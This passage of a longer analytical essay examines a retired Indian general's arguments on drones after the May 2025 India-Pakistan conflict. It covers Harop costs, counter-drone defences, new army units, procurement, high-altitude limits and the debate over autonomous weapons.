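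The government's account is much more confident. On 14 May the Press Information Bureau described an "impenetrable wall" of air defences and loitering munitions "each finding and destroying high-value targets". The first claim does not fit the damage officers had reported at four air force stations on 10 May. The second cannot be right, because General Chauhan later described a Harop that found no radar and came down on the Kirana Hills. Chauhan has also said that the employment of drones has been "very, very revolutionary". That is easier to reconcile with Hooda's view, since Chauhan was speaking of warfare in general and Hooda would agree with him about Ukraine.

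Independent assessments fall between the two. *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy* (Tarapore, 2026) finds that India's air defences held against attacks mainly by small drones and that India largely prevailed at the tactical level. It adds that India's greatest losses came from artillery fire across the Line of Control, which probably killed dozens of civilians. The CHPM study also concludes that Pakistan's drones and missiles failed to get through. Neither source gives a reliable count of drones launched and stopped, and Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) warns that unprecedented amounts of false information still obscure what happened.

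### What a Harop buys

Hooda's main criticism of India's own drones is their price. He gives no source for his figure of $700,000 for a Harop, which would buy 1,400 quadcopters at $500 each. If Pakistan shot down 77 Harops by 9 May, as it claims, India lost $54 million worth of them. India claims to have hit one air defence system and one radar in those two days. If both sides' claims are true, India used about 38 munitions, worth $27 million, for each success. The true cost was probably lower, because Pakistan's count must have included cheaper drones, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs article also finds very few hits for the number launched.

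Yet 108,000 quadcopters would not have hit those radars, because their range is too short. Hooda's price comparison shows what the army gives up when it buys specialised munitions. It is a good argument for equipping infantry units with quadcopters, but not evidence that the air force chose the wrong weapon for hunting radars.

The long-range strike drone is a closer rival to the Harop. Twenty Shaheds cost about as much as one Harop and could attack a radar that stays in one place, but not one that had moved. Hooda wants India to build medium and long-range strike drones too. He notes that Ukraine took such drones from concept to combat in about six months. He doubts that India could match this in peacetime, but he wants development to be much faster than it is now.

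Pakistan's defence against the Harops gives Hooda some support. One Pakistani source told Reuters that its forces set up decoy radars to attract the Harops, or waited until the munitions neared the end of their flight time and dropped below 3,000 feet, where guns could reach them. Pakistan gains whenever India uses a $700,000 munition on a dummy radar. An attacker with plenty of cheap drones could send those first to find out which radars were real, then use the Harops on them. India would need both weapons to do this, with many more cheap drones than Harops.

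Missiles may take over this job instead. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article predicts that both air forces will turn to anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals as the Harpy does but are harder to shoot down. India did not use its existing ones in the conflict, probably because they reach only 60 and 110 km and aircraft stayed on their own side of the border. The newer Rudram-I and Rudram-II have reported ranges of 200 and 300 km. If they replace the Harop against radars, Hooda's argument for cheap drones will rest mainly on what soldiers need at the front.

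### A defence that faced little danger

Hooda calls India's counter-drone effort commendable and gives much of the credit to old anti-aircraft guns, the L-70, ZU-23 and Shilka. The army still had them partly because their replacements were late. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, the army had fitted the guns with new optical sights and motors and supplied shells that burst in the air, which suit small targets. The crews knew where to look from networks that combined army and air force radars. Narang told Reuters that the guns did "ten times better" than he had expected.

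He still warns the military not to "rest on its laurels", because most of the drones posed little direct threat. Another reason for caution, which he does not spell out, is that a probing drone can succeed even if it is destroyed, because the defenders may have to reveal their positions by switching on radars and opening fire. Indian officials thought Pakistan was testing the defences and gathering intelligence. Ahmad writes that Pakistan held its fire against India's drones to avoid revealing its own positions. A second wave, with warheads, would be harder to stop if Pakistan had already learned where the defences were.

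He proposes separate measures for front-line troops and for the larger formations behind them. The troops would get portable jammers and AI-assisted rifle sights. The sights track a drone and calculate where the soldier must aim, which is very difficult by eye. Rifles would also work at close range against fibre-optic drones, which jammers cannot stop.

At the operational level he wants three layers:

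- Radar and other sensors detect drones at long range.
- Jamming or spoofing disrupts them at middle distance.
- Guns, missiles or other "kinetic" weapons destroy the ones that get close.

The order makes sense on cost because a jammer uses no ammunition and can affect several drones at once, leaving fewer targets for the guns and missiles. India already had much of this in May 2025. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the head of military operations, described a defence that began at the border with counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired weapons and continued inland with older guns and modern missiles. Hooda would add equipment for ordinary infantry, and perhaps new units that put radars, guns and electronic warfare under one commander.

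The "other sensors", such as cameras and microphones, deserve more attention than Hooda gives them, because long-range drone-detection radar emits the signals that Harpy-type munitions home in on. He also doesn't address drones that get through all three layers. Ladwig, a political scientist at King's College London, recommends layered defences too, but adds that bases and supplies should be hardened and spread out to survive the first strikes.

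### Four days and a long war

Hooda raises the objection to his own argument that a four-day conflict cannot be compared with the war in Ukraine. He sees merit in it, but replies that such a short conflict is then not a reliable blueprint for future conflicts either. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the operation proved India's drones and defences sufficient, but it leaves open whether Ukraine is a better guide.

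Operation Sindoor is in some ways a poor test of the lessons of Ukraine. Small drones earned their reputation there by attacking columns of vehicles and exposed assault troops, but neither army tried to take territory in May 2025, so those targets were absent. A factory's monthly output also doesn't matter much in a conflict that ends within four days, because each side fights with the weapons it already has. And India had an air force that could hit enemy bases with about fifty long-range weapons in one morning, which Ukraine did not. If future conflicts with Pakistan look like this one, India should probably buy missiles and air defences before it buys hundreds of thousands of quadcopters.

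The artillery duels, which caused India's worst losses, are the exception, because small drones are good at finding guns and correcting fire. Infantry on the Line of Control could use Hooda's $500 drones for this even in a four-day conflict, without advancing across the border.

Ukraine becomes a better model if the next conflict lasts longer. General Chauhan said in August 2025 that governments are more willing to use force because short conflicts can now achieve political aims. But a government that starts a war expecting it to be short cannot be sure it will be. Tarapore expects the next India-Pakistan conflict to skip the earlier stages of escalation and begin with fighting between the two armed forces, with both sides striking hard for an early advantage. He also warns against judging China by Pakistan's Chinese-made equipment, because China's own forces have better versions, in larger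 numbers, and train to higher standards. In a war with China, India could not rely on defences that have so far faced mostly small, unarmed drones, or on a ceasefire after 88 hours.

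## The forces, weapons and autonomy he wants for India

Hooda set out most of his programme in his spring 2025 column for The Tribune, a few weeks before Operation Sindoor. He started with doctrine, arguing that "technology sans doctrine is of little use", then moved on to new units and the industry to supply them. In October 2025, as the three services prepared for Cold Start, India's largest drone exercise up to then, he made a similar case to Krishnan. He said India needed a strategy covering which types of drones to buy, how to use them, how to team them with crewed systems, and how to build up industrial capacity.

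His 2026 statements deal with wider subjects. The two pieces he published in March are about the defence ministry's plan for the forces up to 2047. The published outline of his May video interview, Asianet Newsable's *Lt Gen Hooda EXCLUSIVE* (2026), lists precision weapons and coordination between the services but has no item on drones.

India has since done much of what Hooda recommended, though there is no sign that he influenced it. H. S. Panag, another former head of Northern Command, traces the army's reorganisation back to 2018 in ThePrint's *Rudra, Bhairav commandos, Shaktibaan to drone platoons*. Panag had also published a wish list for drone units in early 2025.

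### Doctrine

Hooda wants troops to disperse and local commanders to make more decisions, but he doesn't say which decisions to delegate, or how far down. Settling that is harder for India than for Ukraine, because a company commander who can launch a loitering munition across the Line of Control without asking permission can hit a gun before it moves, but can also widen a crisis that two nuclear-armed governments are trying to limit.

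It is unclear whether Indian commanders have gained any authority. In January 2026 General Upendra Dwivedi, then the army chief, said the army would spend that year and the next on networking and data, according to The Tribune's *Army boosts combat edge with drones, AI, strike units*. A better network gives a junior officer the information to act alone, but it also lets a distant headquarters watch the same video and intervene.

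Hooda wants the Air Force to use drones for surveillance, electronic warfare and other risky tasks while crewed aircraft deliver the main strikes. India did a simple version of this on 10 May 2025, when it sent decoys and Harops ahead of its fighters. Closer teaming, in which a pilot directs drones in flight, is some way off. Bedi and Singh report that the CATS Warrior, an Indian drone intended to fly with fighters, was still in development in March 2026. The idea has wide support. Anil Chopra, a retired air marshal, makes much the same case for integration in Rana's *‘The future isn’t manned vs unmanned’* (2026).

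The Navy has more left to do. Hooda wants it to use drones for strategic strikes, team them with crewed ships, and rethink how it protects coasts and harbours from surface and underwater drones. He is thinking of the Black Sea, where some Ukrainian boats also carried aerial drones to attack gas platforms. Bedi and Singh call maritime drones the most underdeveloped part of India's inventory relative to its needs, given that it has 7,516 km of coastline and 1,382 islands to protect. It is unclear how much the Navy has done about harbour defence.

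### New units

Hooda writes that "merely allocating drones to existing units" will waste them. He wants specialised drone units in all three services, and more electronic warfare and counter-drone units. On 26 July 2025 Dwivedi announced a reorganisation of the army that included several kinds of new unit. The table combines Panag's account of the announcement with The Tribune's report on progress about a year after Operation Sindoor.

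| Unit | What it is | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ashni | Drone platoon inside an infantry battalion | In all 385 infantry battalions |
| Shaktibaan | Artillery regiment with loitering munitions and swarm drones | About 25, going to the Pakistani and Chinese fronts |
| Divyastra | Artillery battery with surveillance drones and counter-drone systems | Some raised, number not public |
| Rudra | Brigade that combines infantry, tanks, artillery, special forces and drones | Some formed, number not public |
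| Bhairav | Light commando battalion of 250 soldiers | 5 raised out of 30 planned |

The Shaktibaan regiments are the closest match to Hooda's advice. The army has also raised electronic warfare brigades, which The Week's *From Op Sindoor, border readiness to battlefield transformation* (2026) lists among the new formations of Dwivedi's tenure. The Rudra brigades fit Hooda's wish for drones to fight as part of a combined force, but sources disagree on whether they are the Integrated Battle Groups the army had planned since 2018. Panag took "Rudra" to be a new name for those groups, while The Tribune describes the two separately and reports that the government has only now cleared the battle groups. The Bhairav battalions are small and fast, as a dispersed army needs, but they are commando units, which Hooda did not ask for.

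The Ashni platoons fit his advice less well, because they put drones inside existing battalions. Hooda is not quite consistent on this, since he also argues that drones change war once ordinary infantry have thousands of them. Panag writes that front-line soldiers can use simple drones as an extra weapon, while advanced ones require trained specialists and their own organisation. That division could reconcile Hooda's two views, and Ukraine has organised its drones in both ways.

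Bedi and Singh put the army's target for the Ashni programme at more than 100,000 drones for 380 battalions, or about 260 each. Kumar (2025), in *Autonomous Drones*, cites Ukrainian operators who put the success rate of inexpensive FPV missions at 10 to 15 per cent. At that rate, even if all 260 were attack drones, a battalion could expect only 26 to 39 hits. Ukraine, at its 2025 rate of use, would go through 100,000 drones in about two weeks.

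The low success rate is partly due to a lack of skill, though even experienced pilots in Ukraine did not exceed 50 per cent. India has expanded basic training quickly. The army has drone centres at 19 training establishments, had trained over 50,000 people by March 2026, and wants every soldier trained by 2027, according to The Tribune's *Operation Sindoor accelerated indigenous drone development and counter-measures*. Also in March 2026, Bedi and Singh complained that the Ashni programme had no matching supply of operators, and proposed a dedicated training corps. Both accounts could be right, because a soldier who can fly a quadcopter still needs much more training to hit a moving vehicle through jamming.

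The services have yet to settle whether drones should have their own force. Bedi and Singh welcome the Drone Force announced in the 2047 plan, and want it to have its own budget and control over what all three services buy. In October 2026 A. P. Singh, the Air Force chief, ruled out a separate force for the Air Force. IANS's *Drones not revolutionary but evolutionary for IAF* (2026) reports that he called drones "evolutionary" for the Air Force and said they had to work alongside other weapons, but that specialised drone units already existed and could grow in number. Hooda's view is closer to the Air Force chief's. In his column, he asks for specialised units within each service and warns against treating drones as standalone assets.

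### Production and procurement

Hooda wants mass production, much more work for civilian firms, and more agile procurement. In May 2022 he had already told Dutta (2022), in *Modi@8*, that modernisation had to keep pace with future challenges, particularly from China. In his 2023 AI brief he called traditional military procurement unsuitable for fast-changing technology.

India has taken large steps towards buying drones in quantity. In June 2026 it was preparing to order more than $2 billion worth, mostly from Indian companies, according to *India bets big on domestic drones for future warfare* (Krishnan, 2026). The number of drones depends heavily on their type. At the prices Hooda uses, $2 billion would buy four million quadcopters or fewer than 3,000 Harops, and the order reportedly mixes reconnaissance drones, logistics drones, loitering munitions and strike systems. Indian drones may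 also cost more than he assumes. Bedi and Singh price one Indian FPV model at 140,000 rupees, around $1,600, which is about three times his lower figure for a quadcopter.

In April 2026 the army published a technology roadmap listing 30 types of drone and loitering munition in 80 variants. The roadmap partly provides the list of types Hooda called for in his DW interview. So many variants could split production into small batches and make each drone more expensive. But Ukraine adopted almost 200 Ukrainian-made models from 2022, according to Kumar, and still built nearly two million drones in 2024.

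Procurement has changed less. Konark Rai, who runs a defence start-up that sells drones to the military, told Krishnan that India had adequate policies to support manufacturing but needed faster testing, certification and purchasing. Rai would gain from quicker orders, but the Air Force chief made a similar complaint in July 2026, warning that "technology delayed is technology denied" (ANI, *Air Force Chief Stresses Deep-Tech Push for India's Drone Warfare*, 2026). *The War of Disruption* (Raman, 2026), a paper on what India should learn from the US-Iran war, also concludes that the main constraint on Indian forces is institutional.

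India still depends on imports for some of the weapons Hooda cares most about. Bedi and Singh note that all its loitering munitions for attacking air defences come from abroad, and that in early 2026 it bought dozens of jet-powered attack drones from Belarus with a range of 150 km. India's own long-range designs were not yet in service.

Pakistan is building up too. According to Hasnain's *Beyond Conventional War*, it signed a three-year agreement with a Turkish company on 18 September 2026 for 100,000 FPV attack drones, which allows for local assembly. The order averages under 3,000 drones a month, which is tiny by Ukrainian standards but large compared with Pakistan's drone raids of May 2025, which were mostly unarmed.

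### Tanks and artillery

Manoj Pande, Dwivedi's predecessor as army chief, doesn't think future wars will be fought by drones alone. In Business Today's *'Drones are key, but tanks still matter'* (2025), he argues that India will still need tanks, artillery and infantry on its contested borders with Pakistan and China, and that no army can replace its whole inventory at once. He would rather improve the old weapons. A tank gun reaches about 3.5 km, but a tank that carried its own drone could find targets 8 km away.

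Hooda would probably agree with most of this. He wants drones used in combined-arms operations, in which infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft cover one another's weaknesses. Since 2022 he has held that land power decides wars. Pande names drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare as priorities.

Raj Shukla, a retired lieutenant general, takes the opposite side. He told the Indian channel NDTV that drones and AI had made armoured divisions and field artillery almost ineffective in Ukraine, and that the armoured divisions India still kept on its western border were built for an earlier era. His remarks come second-hand from a Chinese report, 中华网's *印度陆军退役中将：现代战争早已进入“无人机时刻”，而印度还没睡醒* (2026), which may have picked out the harshest ones about India.

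Pande's tank with a drone would see further but be no safer from enemy drones. In Ukraine, fibre-optic drones reach 10 to 25 km, so they could attack such a tank long before its own drone found a target. Whether India should keep its armoured divisions therefore depends largely on whether counter-drone systems can work while moving with them. Operation Sindoor provides no evidence on this, because India's guns defended its own territory and neither side sent tanks forward.

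Panag suggests a compromise of cutting each armoured regiment to 31 tanks, which would free 980 tanks for about 31 more regiments and spread India's armour across smaller combined-arms formations. Artillery faces less of a challenge, partly because it is absorbing the new weapons and includes the Shaktibaan regiments. Dwivedi told Rana (2026), in *‘Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge’*, that advanced artillery and long-range precision fire were among the army's priorities. He also told Singh (2026), in *‘Drones a decisive force, army boosting capabilities’*, about plans to link drones with artillery, air defence and electronic warfare.

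None of these officers says how to divide the money. Hooda doesn't say how many drone units the army should have, how large their budget should be, or what the army should stop buying to pay for them. Without those details, supporters of tanks and supporters of drones can both accept the principle of "combined arms".

### Cheap drones in the Himalayas

Hooda once commanded the troops in Ladakh, but his spring 2025 column does not discuss altitude. Most of the evidence from Ukraine comes from low, fairly flat country. At 5,000 metres the air is only about 60 per cent as dense as at sea level. A quadcopter has to spin its rotors nearly 30 per cent faster and use nearly 30 per cent more power to hover there, which cuts its flight time by more than a fifth. To hover on the same power as at sea level, a 2 kg drone would have to shed about 300 grams, a large part of the explosive it might otherwise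 carry. Cold also weakens the battery, and ridges block the radio link.

Larger rotors and better batteries can make up for much of this, but they raise the price. India already flies purpose-built cargo drones to high forward posts, so some drones can work in the mountains, but a $500 quadcopter may not. Bedi and Singh want a competition for a cheap interceptor drone that can work at up to 5,000 metres, which suggests India doesn't yet have one.

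Jamming may be as big a problem as thin air. Bedi and Singh expect China to jam satellite navigation and radio links along the border, and want at least half of India's FPV drones to use optical fibre or AI guidance. Fibre snags on rocks as well as trees, so some drones would have to rely on onboard software instead.

### Autonomy

Hooda barely discusses autonomy in his columns about drones. He doesn't discuss it in the spring of 2025, and in July he recommends AI only for soldiers' rifle sights. Some of his proposals still depend on autonomy, because a fighter pilot cannot steer several drones by hand while flying, and a drone that has lost its radio link needs software to finish its mission.

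He covers the subject more fully in his February 2023 brief on military AI for the Delhi Policy Group. He points out that an algorithm must be trained on data from the environment where it will operate, so desert images are of little use for a system meant for high altitude. An Indian drone that recognises vehicles in Rajasthan might fail to recognise them in the snow of Ladakh. He also wants enough computing power "at the edge", meaning at or near the user, because a unit under attack cannot count on a connection to a distant data centre. He warns too that an enemy could corrupt the data a system depends on.

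Hooda writes that many AI systems are black boxes, making decisions their users cannot explain. He mentions an American research programme on "explainable AI", but says that making a system's reasoning transparent can limit its ability to reach the best decision. For example, he writes that AI would not have beaten the champions at chess and Go if it had played like a human.

Hooda's comparison with chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because those games have fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a bad move loses only a game. A drone's camera may show half a vehicle under a tree, and a mistake may kill civilians. Even without following every step of the software's calculation, an officer needs some way to know when it is likely to be wrong. Knowing this requires testing the software in realistic conditions as much as explaining how it reached its answer, so Hooda's point about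 local data is more useful than the comparison.

He asks for strict ethical guidelines but says they must not unduly delay adoption and leave India behind its adversaries. He wants to keep humans in the decision loop but doesn't say what that would require, and he concludes that the military needs to debate the balance further.

Kumar sets out the main options, using categories from Human Rights Watch. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it can attack by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets without human input. Hooda's wording could cover either of the first two, which differ greatly when a decision takes seconds.

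Other Indian writers have taken more definite positions for and against autonomy. Bedi and Singh argue that defences against mass drone attacks must be allowed to fire autonomously, because waiting for a person's approval is too slow. Takshashila's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, a think-tank paper on lethal autonomous weapons, recommends that weapons able to loiter for long periods should not attack autonomously, since the chance of misidentifying a target grows with time. The two proposals could be combined, because they deal with different risks. Shooting down an incoming drone seldom endangers anyone except through falling debris, whereas civilians may move close to a target, for example in a bus that parks beside it, while a munition circles for hours.

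Ukraine offers less of a precedent for full autonomy than its reputation suggests. Kumar reports that it bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. In Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 attack deep inside Russia, each of the 117 drones had its own operator. Ukraine currently keeps a person in the loop, with some exceptions, and eventually hopes to automate everything except the decision to attack. News outlets reported autonomous Ukrainian strikes as early as 2023, and in May 2025 a minister announced a "mother drone" that releases two smaller drones able to find and attack targets on their own. *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Singh, 2026) says a reported Russian drone strike revived the debate over autonomy in October 2026, shortly before governments were due to decide the next steps on international rules.

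The Takshashila paper notes that India has so far considered a binding treaty on such weapons premature. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told a UN committee that the country had its own framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, as Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* reports. Its principles include reliability, safety and transparency. Hooda had asked for ethical standards, though he feared that transparency would reduce performance. A drone could meet all three of these principles and still attack without a person's approval.

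India's practice is closer to his advice on organisation. In 2023 he proposed creating an AI directorate at the Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the joint body that serves all three services, and working closely with civilian technology companies. In October 2026 that headquarters signed an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company, for projects across the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). Choosing an Indian company also addresses his 2022 warning about relying on foreign technology firms. The agreement covers research, training, knowledge management and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026), so it may have little to do with weapons.

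AI that only supports decisions can still reduce human control. The Tribune reports that the army's new artillery formations have AI systems that recommend targets. A person may approve each recommendation, but Hooda also wants attacks to follow detection within minutes or seconds, and an officer with ten seconds to decide can do little more than accept it. India has already gone beyond decision support with the Harpy, which selects the particular radar it attacks.
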